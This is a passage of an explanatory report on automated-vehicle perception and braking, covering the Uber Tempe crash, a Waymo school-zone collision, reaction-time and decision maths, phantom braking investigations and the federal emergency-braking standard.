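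Adding the map to four existing fusion systems raised their scores on a standard 100-point detection measure by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The best of the four, which already adapted its weights well, gained almost nothing. The stronger argument for the map is that an engineer can look up how much weight the software gives the camera at a point 40 metres behind the car, and challenge it. But the map leaves out weather and lighting, which are among the main reasons for carrying several kinds of sensor.

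Listing everything that any sensor reports also works badly. In tests reported in *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), such a list included 92.5% of the real objects, but only 78.2% of its entries were correct, and it resolved none of the conflicts between sensors. Asking a language model to tidy the list resolved 2.3% of the conflicts, but added 0.9 nonexistent objects per scene and reduced the share of real objects included to 79.1%. A purpose-built coordination step resolved 91.7% of the conflicts.

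### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The fusion software in Uber's test car ranked some tracking methods above others and newer detections above older ones, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and reported no sensor failure on the night it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue, a street-lit road in Tempe.

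| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between static and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static |
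| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and car plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software needed at least two positions to work out which way something was moving. Each time it gave Herzberg a new label, it discarded her earlier positions and lost her direction. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have covered about 3.5 metres between 5.2 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and an unbroken track would have made that movement obvious.

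The software had other faults besides losing the history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history. It still gave the label more weight than her movement and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it was designed to assume that vehicles and bicycles follow the traffic. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

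### When did the car have to brake?

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up, known as jerk, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. From 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, the car would travel 25.3 metres during the build-up and still be doing 14.8 metres a second. The full stopping distance was therefore

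$$d = \left(19.7 \times 1.4 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^3}{6}\right) + \frac{14.8^2}{2 \times 7} = 25.3 + 15.6 \approx 41 \text{ metres}$$

The car needed 41 metres to stop, 13 of them because of the jerk limit. At 44 mph it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. At that point the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. It did not place her even partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact.

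Uber's software also suppressed hard braking for one second in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking or jerk. After that second, the car braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within those same limits. But a collision that it could not avoid within the limits at the start would be even harder to avoid a second later, unless the hazard had moved or had never existed. The design therefore almost guaranteed that the car would not brake hard for a real obstacle that it had recognised late.

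Removing only the suppression would have made little difference. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph because its braking built up slowly. The police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked that hard immediately, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Real brakes take a moment to act, so it might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

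### The brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo's own emergency braking system did not have Uber's suppression period, but it was off that night because of the radar interference and unranked braking commands described earlier. Volvo later simulated how the system would have responded in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the simulations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

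Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the brake's stated range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

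### The person behind the wheel

Uber's design depended on the operator to brake in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and about five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

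The operator's distraction does not excuse the design. Suppressing the brakes made sense only if someone was ready to use them, yet the software did not alert her when the suppression began. According to the NTSB's final account, the alarm came only when the one-second suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software alerted her at the start.

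### What Uber changed

Uber removed the suppression and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe and quadrupled the jerk limit. At 44 mph, the new limit would cut the stopping distance from 41 metres to 31. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo brake could stay on, and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority when both command braking. The NTSB says only that the priority depends on the circumstances.

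Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Would earlier detection have helped?

Earlier detection would probably not have helped Herzberg much. The radar detected her when she was about 107 metres away, 3.5 seconds before the last moment Uber's system could have stopped for her. In simulations, Volvo's braking system detected her only when she was 50 metres away and still avoided her in most cases.

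If the software had settled on "pedestrian" by 4 seconds before impact and tracked her movement, even gentle braking would have been enough. The car could also have slowed without settling on a label. It was about 72 metres away when the label began to change repeatedly, 3.8 seconds before impact. Light braking at 2 metres per second squared from that point would have brought it to her path almost a second later, at 24 mph instead of 39. By then she would have walked more than a metre further and might have been clear. However, a car that braked whenever its labels kept changing would also slow down for many objects that turn out to be harmless.

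## Does reacting faster lead to better decisions?

Uber's car had time to avoid Elaine Herzberg and did not use it. Other hazards leave so little time that a fraction of a second decides whether the car hits someone. During the response time $t$, a car travelling at speed $v$ keeps going at full speed and covers a distance $vt$. It then brakes at a steady rate $a$, which takes $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed while braking is half of $v$, so it covers a further $v^2/2a$ before it stops:

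$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the formula gives these distances.

| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1.5 s | 16.8 m | 8.9 m | 25.7 m |
| 25 mph | 1.0 s | 11.2 m | 8.9 m | 20.1 m |
| 65 mph | 1.5 s | 43.6 m | 60.3 m | 103.9 m |
| 65 mph | 1.0 s | 29.1 m | 60.3 m | 89.4 m |

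Reacting half a second sooner shortens the stopping distance by 5.6 metres at 25 mph and 14.5 metres at 65 mph. If an obstacle appears just far enough away for a car with a one-second response to stop, a car that responds half a second later and brakes equally hard will hit it at 20 mph from an initial speed of 25 mph, or at 32 mph from 65 mph.

Reacting faster does not shorten the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. For a car travelling at 25 mph with a response time of 1.5 seconds, slowing down by 5 mph beforehand shortens the stopping distance by 6.6 metres, a metre more than cutting the response time by half a second.

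### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

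Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model.

The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo. It is consistent with Waymo's estimate of 14 mph for a human driver. At 8.3 metres per second squared, the hardest braking in Waymo's model of a human driver, a car needs about 3 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.1 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The human would therefore have begun braking 1.9 metres further on, or a quarter of a second later. That is a believable and fairly modest advantage for a computer, but it would have made a large difference to the girl, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the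 energy of one at 6 mph.

The same figures also support Waymo's critics. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph over a given distance could stop in that distance from $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2}$, or about 16 mph. The crash happened some 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph school zone, where the limit rose to 25. If the car had stayed at 15 mph for those 12 metres and had the same warning, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. A human driver travelling at 14 mph with a one-second response would probably have stopped in time too.

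Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would expect children to dart out at school drop-off and would slow down before seeing one. He assumes that Waymo's car took no such precaution, because the company would have mentioned it if it had. The NTSB later reported that the car was traveling 8 mph under the limit, which weakens his assumption a little, although the car may have just been picking up speed after the turn.

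Koopman also points out, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ in many other ways, but it shows that quick reactions alone do not make a driver safe. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asks Waymo to release the video so that people can see what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA is also asking about caution, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

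### The human driver in Waymo's model

The 14 mph figure presumably comes from a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used it to test Waymo's software on reconstructed fatal crashes. Waymo's analysts mark when events begin to surprise a driver and when the surprise is complete. The time between these two moments is the ramp-up time. Waymo fitted a line that predicts response time from ramp-up time, using recorded crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road. After the predicted response time, the modelled driver brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.3 seconds, and may also swerve.

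NIEON is a demanding benchmark because it models a driver who never looks away. Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, acknowledges that no real driver can do this. But the benchmark is lenient about how the car was driven before the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the simulated driver copies the Waymo car's movements until the conflict starts, so that the test isolates the emergency response. If Waymo's car had approached the queue in Santa Monica at 25 mph, the simulated driver would have done so too. Both would have hit the girl harder, and Waymo could still have reported that its car did better.

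Waymo also decides how strict the benchmark is by choosing the model's response time, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes. That choice matters a great deal in Santa Monica, where a simulated human who responded a quarter of a second sooner would have matched the car.

The crash reconstructions come from ten years of fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of the simulated conflicts, the Waymo car had to respond urgently to someone else's surprising action. It prevented 12 collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. All four authors worked at Waymo, and two collisions are a small difference, but the company put its own software at a disadvantage by giving every simulated module close to its longest delay. NIEON, which represents a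 sober driver who is always watching the road, got most of the benefit with ordinary human reflexes, so constant attention appears to matter more than the computer's extra speed.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD (for Reference Driver), a model that can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. In principle, it could be used to answer Koopman's question about how fast a careful driver would have passed that queue, but the published tests have not covered such a case. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested the underlying model on three conflicts between two vehicles, with no pedestrians.

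### The record over 271 million miles

One crash is little evidence of how often Waymo's cars hurt people. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over that distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

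The method is reasonable. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and the human rates from police records and mileage in the same cities. It then adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that about 32% are not reported to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Anyone can check the crash list. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis of this kind, covered 56.7 million miles.

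Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers has limits, some of which the company acknowledges. The human benchmarks leave out freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not suit each city. The average human driver is also an easier standard than NIEON, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Crash counts also leave out cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Koopman says the available data suggest Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, though he does not show his calculation.

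The record is strong evidence that the cars crash less on city streets, but much weaker evidence about the effect of reaction speed, because the cars also never get tired and can monitor every direction at once. Nobody has separated these effects.

### When should the car wait?

A fast response is only useful if the hazard is real. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $H$ the harm that acting now would avoid, and $N$ the harm that needless action would cause. Acting now can be right only if

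$$p\,H > (1-p)\,N$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake once the probability $p$ that a pedestrian is in its path passes about 1%. If a lorry is following so closely that braking needlessly is a quarter as bad as hitting the pedestrian, $p$ has to reach 20%.

This condition compares acting now with not acting at all. The car can also take another reading, which gives it a better estimate of $p$ but costs distance. That distance costs nothing while the car still has room to stop. Once the last moment for braking has passed, each further delay $\tau$ adds to the impact speed:

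$$v_{impact} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\tau}$$

At 25 mph, braking a tenth of a second too late means hitting the obstacle at about 9 mph, and two tenths means about 12 mph. A planner can include this cost by comparing action now with action after one more reading. Suppose that reading will confirm a real hazard with probability $h$ and wrongly confirm a false one with probability $f$. Acting now is better if

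$$p\,(H_{now} - h\,H_{later}) > (1-p)(1-f)\,N$$

In an example with invented values, $p$ is 0.3, $h$ is 0.99, $f$ is 0.1, $N$ is 5 and $H_{now}$ is 100. With plenty of road left, $H_{later}$ is also 100. The left side is then 0.3 and the right side is 3.15, so the car should look again. If the evidence is the same but waiting would reduce the avoidable harm, $H_{later}$, to 60, the left side rises to about 12 and the car should brake at once.

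The car can also ease off the accelerator in the meantime. This does little harm if the hazard is false, so even a very small probability $p$ that the hazard is real justifies it. This is the reasoning behind Koopman's point that a car could slow a little at school drop-off for children it has not yet seen.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a formal version of the decision to wait during the Second World War, for testing munitions. His sequential test asks how much more likely each reading would be if the hazard were real than if it were not, and multiplies the answers together:

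$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{hazard})}{P(x_i \mid \text{no hazard})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$th reading, $\alpha$ is the tolerable rate of false alarms, and $\beta$ is the tolerable rate of misses. The car acts when $\Lambda_n$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, dismisses the hazard when $\Lambda_n$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise takes another reading.

Suppose a detector fires in 90% of readings when a pedestrian is present and in 10% when none is. Each detection multiplies $\Lambda$ by 9, and each blank reading divides it by 9. If the designers accept one false alarm in 500 and one miss in 100, the car acts once $\Lambda$ reaches 495. Three straight detections are enough, since they bring $\Lambda$ to 729. If one reading is blank, the car needs five in total. A more accurate detector, with rates of 99% and 1%, needs only two straight detections. Wald and Jacob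 Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average, if the readings are independent.

Wald's test assigns the same penalty to every reading, but in traffic the risk of waiting for another reading grows as the hazard gets closer, so the threshold for acting should fall. Unlike in Wald's setting, a hazard can also begin partway through the test, such as when someone standing at the kerb steps off it.

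How soon the car should act also depends on how likely a hazard was before any detection. The odds that a hazard is real are the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda$, and under the first condition above the car should act when those odds exceed $N/H$. If $N/H$ is 1 to 20, then on an empty road with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, $\Lambda$ must exceed 50, which takes two detections from the first detector. Beside a school, with prior odds of 1 to 50, $\Lambda$ must exceed only 2.5, and one detection is enough. A car that sets the prior odds by location can therefore react one reading sooner with the same sensors.

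Schumann and colleagues model human drivers in a similar way. Their simulated driver accumulates surprise and changes plan when it reaches a threshold. In one run, a car ahead braked, and the driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive it, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. In another, an oncoming car cut steeply across the lane. The driver's first change of plan achieved little because the other car's path was too uncertain. About half a second later, the other car had moved far enough across to leave a gap, and the driver steered through it.

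Waiting did not always work. When the oncoming car came in at a shallower angle, straight at the driver, most human participants in a driving simulator crashed, and so did the model in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate to 51.6%. This is only a simulation, but it is good evidence that fast computing is useful for more than acting sooner. With the same road and the same information, the model chose better when it could consider more plans.

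### Three readings in a row

Many systems use the persistence check, a simpler rule than Wald's. A sensor that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 an hour. If it raises one false alarm per 100,000 readings, a car that brakes on every alarm would brake needlessly 0.36 times an hour, or about once every three hours. A fleet the size of Waymo's, with 4,488 cars each driving ten hours a day, would do so about 16,000 times a day.

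A car could instead wait for three successive readings before reacting. If errors are independent, the chance of three false ones in a row is $10^{-15}$, and one car would have to drive for about three million years to produce a false alarm. That would be well worth the delay of two extra readings, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph covers 3.6 metres.

Errors in successive readings are seldom independent, though. A reflection on a wet road, for example, is still there a tenth of a second later. If each false reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the check removes only three-quarters of the false alarms. The fleet would still brake unnecessarily about 4,000 times a day, and the check would still delay every car's reaction by 0.2 seconds.

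The check also causes a longer delay for the people who are hardest to see. If the detector finds a pedestrian in only 70% of readings, getting three detections in a row takes 6.4 readings on average, compared with 1.4 for a single detection. The check then adds half a second instead of 0.2 seconds. Wald's test adds less delay in this case because a blank reading lowers the total without resetting it.

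A sensor with twice as many readings a second would halve the minimum delay from the check, to 0.1 seconds. The gain would be smaller if readings taken closer together share more of their errors. This is still a strong argument for fast sensing, since it lets a car both check its evidence and brake in time.

### How speed makes a wrong decision worse

An automated car that reacts quickly can act before it receives the evidence that would correct its decision. This happened in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi restarted 0.05 seconds after stopping and drove on with a pedestrian beneath it. A camera running at 20 frames a second takes one picture in 0.05 seconds.

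Reacting faster can also leave less time for another subsystem or a human to step in. If a car swerves into the next lane within a second of a bad decision, a remote assistant whose video is two seconds behind will see the swerve only after it is over. A passenger or nearby driver would probably also react too late. In the simulator study that Schumann and colleagues used, drivers took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer after an oncoming car began to drift towards them. The argument for a delay before the car acts is not backed by evidence from a crash, and a delay helps only if somebody is ready to intervene, which Uber's operator was not during the one-second delay in Tempe.

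Waymo's crash record suggests, but does not establish, that sudden braking by its cars can surprise drivers behind them. Front-to-rear collisions with injuries showed the smallest improvement, with 88 against an expected 169. That is a drop of 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Reacting faster does little to protect a stationary car from being hit from behind, so the improvement would probably be smaller even if Waymo's cars never braked abruptly. The totals do not separate those crashes from any in which a sudden stop surprised the driver behind.

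Faster braking could still plausibly lead to a rear-end collision. A human driver often sees the same hazard as the car in front and starts to slow for it. If the car in front brakes before the hazard is visible from behind, the brake lights are the only warning. Schumann and colleagues' model of a driver needed about a second to brake even at short distances, and sometimes crashed when following only half a second behind. Engineers can test for this in advance. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations in which the Waymo car slows for a pedestrian and a model of the driver behind brakes or swerves after a human response time.

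Strong corrections become unstable when they rely on old information. Suppose a car is 20 cm to the right of its lane's centre and, in every planning cycle, steers back by half the error it measures. With fresh measurements, it is 10 cm off after one cycle and 5 cm after two. If each measurement is three cycles old, the car keeps correcting an error it has already removed. It swings to 25 cm left of centre, then 30 cm right, and the swings keep growing. Correcting only a fifth of the error per cycle lets it settle after overshooting by about 4 cm. This is established mathematics. The driving models that failed almost every simulated route with 200 ms of added delay show how badly old information can affect steering, but not that this mechanism was responsible. Reducing the delay or correcting more gently fixes the instability, so shorter latency makes the car safer here, while speeding up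 the response without also speeding up the information behind it is dangerous.

The last route, one error repeated across a fleet, has the best real-world evidence. Cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as when seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on one day. According to Rivers, each of the two recalls in November 2026 appears to cover the company's whole fleet. At two million miles a week, a fault that appears once in a million miles will appear about twice a week. Quick reactions are only part of the problem, since a car that reacted slowly but had the same wrong priority would also have driven between the cones. But nobody has time to stop a car that enters the lane within a second, and the next car will do the same until someone changes the software or closes the road to the fleet.

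## What happens when a car brakes for something that is not there?

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car suddenly slows for a hazard that does not exist. It is the best-documented way a quick reaction makes things worse, because millions of ordinary cars now have automatic emergency braking (AEB), and their owners complain to the federal government when it brakes without cause.

Some false alarms come from radar, which measures distance and speed well but height badly. Suppose a radar sits half a metre above the road and a bridge crosses five metres up. From 150 metres away, the bridge is only 1.7 degrees above the radar's line of sight, and from 90 metres still less than 3. A radar that cannot resolve such small angles detects a large stationary object straight ahead. The bridge becomes easier to distinguish as the car gets closer, but at 65 mph a car that takes a second to respond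 needs about 90 metres to stop, so it has to decide while the bridge still resembles a stopped lorry. A steel plate over roadworks can cause a similar false alarm because it lies flat but reflects radar strongly. To limit these false alarms, many older systems ignored most stationary radar returns, which also made them bad at braking for stopped vehicles.

Cameras have more trouble with shadows, because a dark edge across the road can look like the base of an obstacle. *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026), an owner's complaint reproduced on vindecoder.site, describes a 2021 Honda Accord that braked at the same two bridge shadows in town. The account is unverified, but if it is accurate, a persistence check would not have helped, because the shadow is there in every reading.

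A car can also slow for a rule that does not apply to it. If its map gives a motorway the 30 mph limit of the slip road beside it, or its camera reads a sign meant for the exit lane, the car brakes even if it perceives the road ahead perfectly.

### What federal investigators found

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022, after a surge of complaints that began in November 2021. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The fault was in the cruise control and driver-assistance software, which was separate from Tesla's automatic emergency braking. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 reports from all sources and no crashes.

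A rough calculation shows why there were no crashes. If a car slows by 15 mph and the driver behind slows in the same way a second and a half later, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 metres. At 65 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres. A driver half a second behind has only 14.5 metres, and a 20 mph slowdown would use up 13 of them. Tesla's drivers also usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

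NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. Complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates in early 2022 probably helped. But complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked for something that was not there.

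Some of Tesla's data also coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This fits poorly with Elon Musk's argument that fewer kinds of sensor mean fewer conflicts. The timing does not prove that removing the radar caused the braking, but removing it clearly did not solve the problem.

Honda's case is more serious because it does concern AEB. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the investigation, citing 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. By April 2024, when NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it had 1,294 complaints. Reports from all sources alleged 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the investigation covered around 3 million vehicles and that NHTSA must upgrade an investigation before it can demand a recall.

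| Cars investigated | Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | Crashes alleged in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 1,182 | 170 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 1,294 | 43 | 31 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 106 | 36 | 3 |

The last row comes from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, a second Honda investigation. Tesla owners filed about four times as many complaints per car as Honda owners but reported no crashes. The most likely reason for the difference in crashes is that automatic emergency braking is designed to brake as hard as it can.

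Honda suggested to NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits, and many owners said dealers had told them the braking was normal. In April 2026 a jury sided with the company in a class action over the same models, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. Three months later, American Honda told dealers in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, and it supplied new software. Honda called this a product update rather than a recall. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its investigation.

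Robotaxis have had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 because they could brake hard without warning. Two motorcyclists had run into the back of its test cars the year before. NHTSA also investigated hard braking and stranded cars at Cruise, and collected data from five other operators for comparison. GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* reports that NHTSA found the danger from a stranded car depends heavily on where it stops and how easily others can detect it.

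### How many crashes does emergency braking prevent?

The benefits of AEB are much larger than the harm in those files. The best recent estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. In January 2025 it reported that AEB had cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. The newer systems, which generally have better sensors and faster software, prevented a larger share of these crashes.

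American drivers had nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Spread over roughly 260 million cars and light trucks, that would be about 25,000 a year for the 3 million Hondas if they had no AEB. If AEB halves that number, it prevents over 12,000 crashes a year. Even if owners reported only one in a hundred of the crashes that false braking caused, the 47 alleged crashes would mean a total of 4,700 over several years.

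The evidence for pedestrians is weaker. PARTS found that pedestrian AEB cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no reduction on unlit roads at night. That gap is serious because 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where the problem is that cars brake too late or not at all.

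### A rule with two tests for false braking

In May 2024 NHTSA tried to close the gap with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which makes AEB compulsory on new light vehicles and sets minimum performance requirements. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and by night. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

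The standard also includes two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. AEB fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 metres per second squared. A typical Tesla slowdown of 15 mph in two seconds would have exceeded that limit.

These are sensible tests of two known causes, but they don't cover bridges or shadows, and a few track runs without false braking are almost no evidence about a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles. NHTSA also considered requiring cars to store data whenever AEB intervened, but did not adopt the requirement. That data would have revealed more about false braking than any track test could.

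Carmakers objected that the standard would itself cause more false alarms (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). They have an interest in cheaper brakes, but the physics partly supports their objection. If automatic emergency braking slows a car at 7 metres per second squared, it has to start 0.8 seconds before the car would otherwise hit a stationary vehicle at 25 mph, and two seconds before at 62 mph. The standard therefore requires the system to decide earlier, when a human driver may be about to change lanes and the sensors have weaker evidence because the obstacle is further away.

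An industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. Despite the headline, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the extension final.

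The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it odd given the government's efforts to bring in driverless cars sooner, since those cars also rely on automatic braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's statement. If NHTSA's estimate of the benefit is right, each year of delay means more deaths, although most new cars already have some form of AEB, so the loss is only the additional lives the standard would save.

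### Do other drivers hit automated cars from behind more often?

Early figures suggested that automated cars were especially prone to rear-end collisions. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that about six in ten of the first 26 crashes were of this type. But a higher share of rear-end collisions does not necessarily mean a higher rate. Among Waymo's front-to-rear and pedestrian collisions that caused injury, 93% were front-to-rear, compared with 65% expected for human drivers, yet Waymo had only about half as many front-to-rear collisions as expected.

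The same figures allow a rough guess about who hit whom. If the human benchmark counts both the striking car and the struck car in each two-car crash, then in about 85 of the 169 front-to-rear crashes expected of human drivers, they would have been hit from behind. If Waymo's cars almost never run into the vehicle in front, they were hit from behind in nearly all of their 88 front-to-rear crashes. On those assumptions, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit anyone else, and the whole improvement comes from Waymo's cars not hitting others.

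That would be neither alarming nor especially impressive. Researchers can't tell from Waymo's totals how many of those crashes followed a needless stop, because the totals don't include how hard each car braked in the last few seconds, what it braked for, or how closely the other driver was following.

Ordinary cars provide better evidence that automatic braking can shift some crashes to the back of the car. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared the same car models with and without these systems. Cars with both systems ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other drivers ran into them 20% more often. If the two kinds of crash start out equally common, then out of every 100 of each, the systems prevent 50 and add 20. The net reduction of 30 crashes is still a clear gain,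 but smaller than the 50% suggests.

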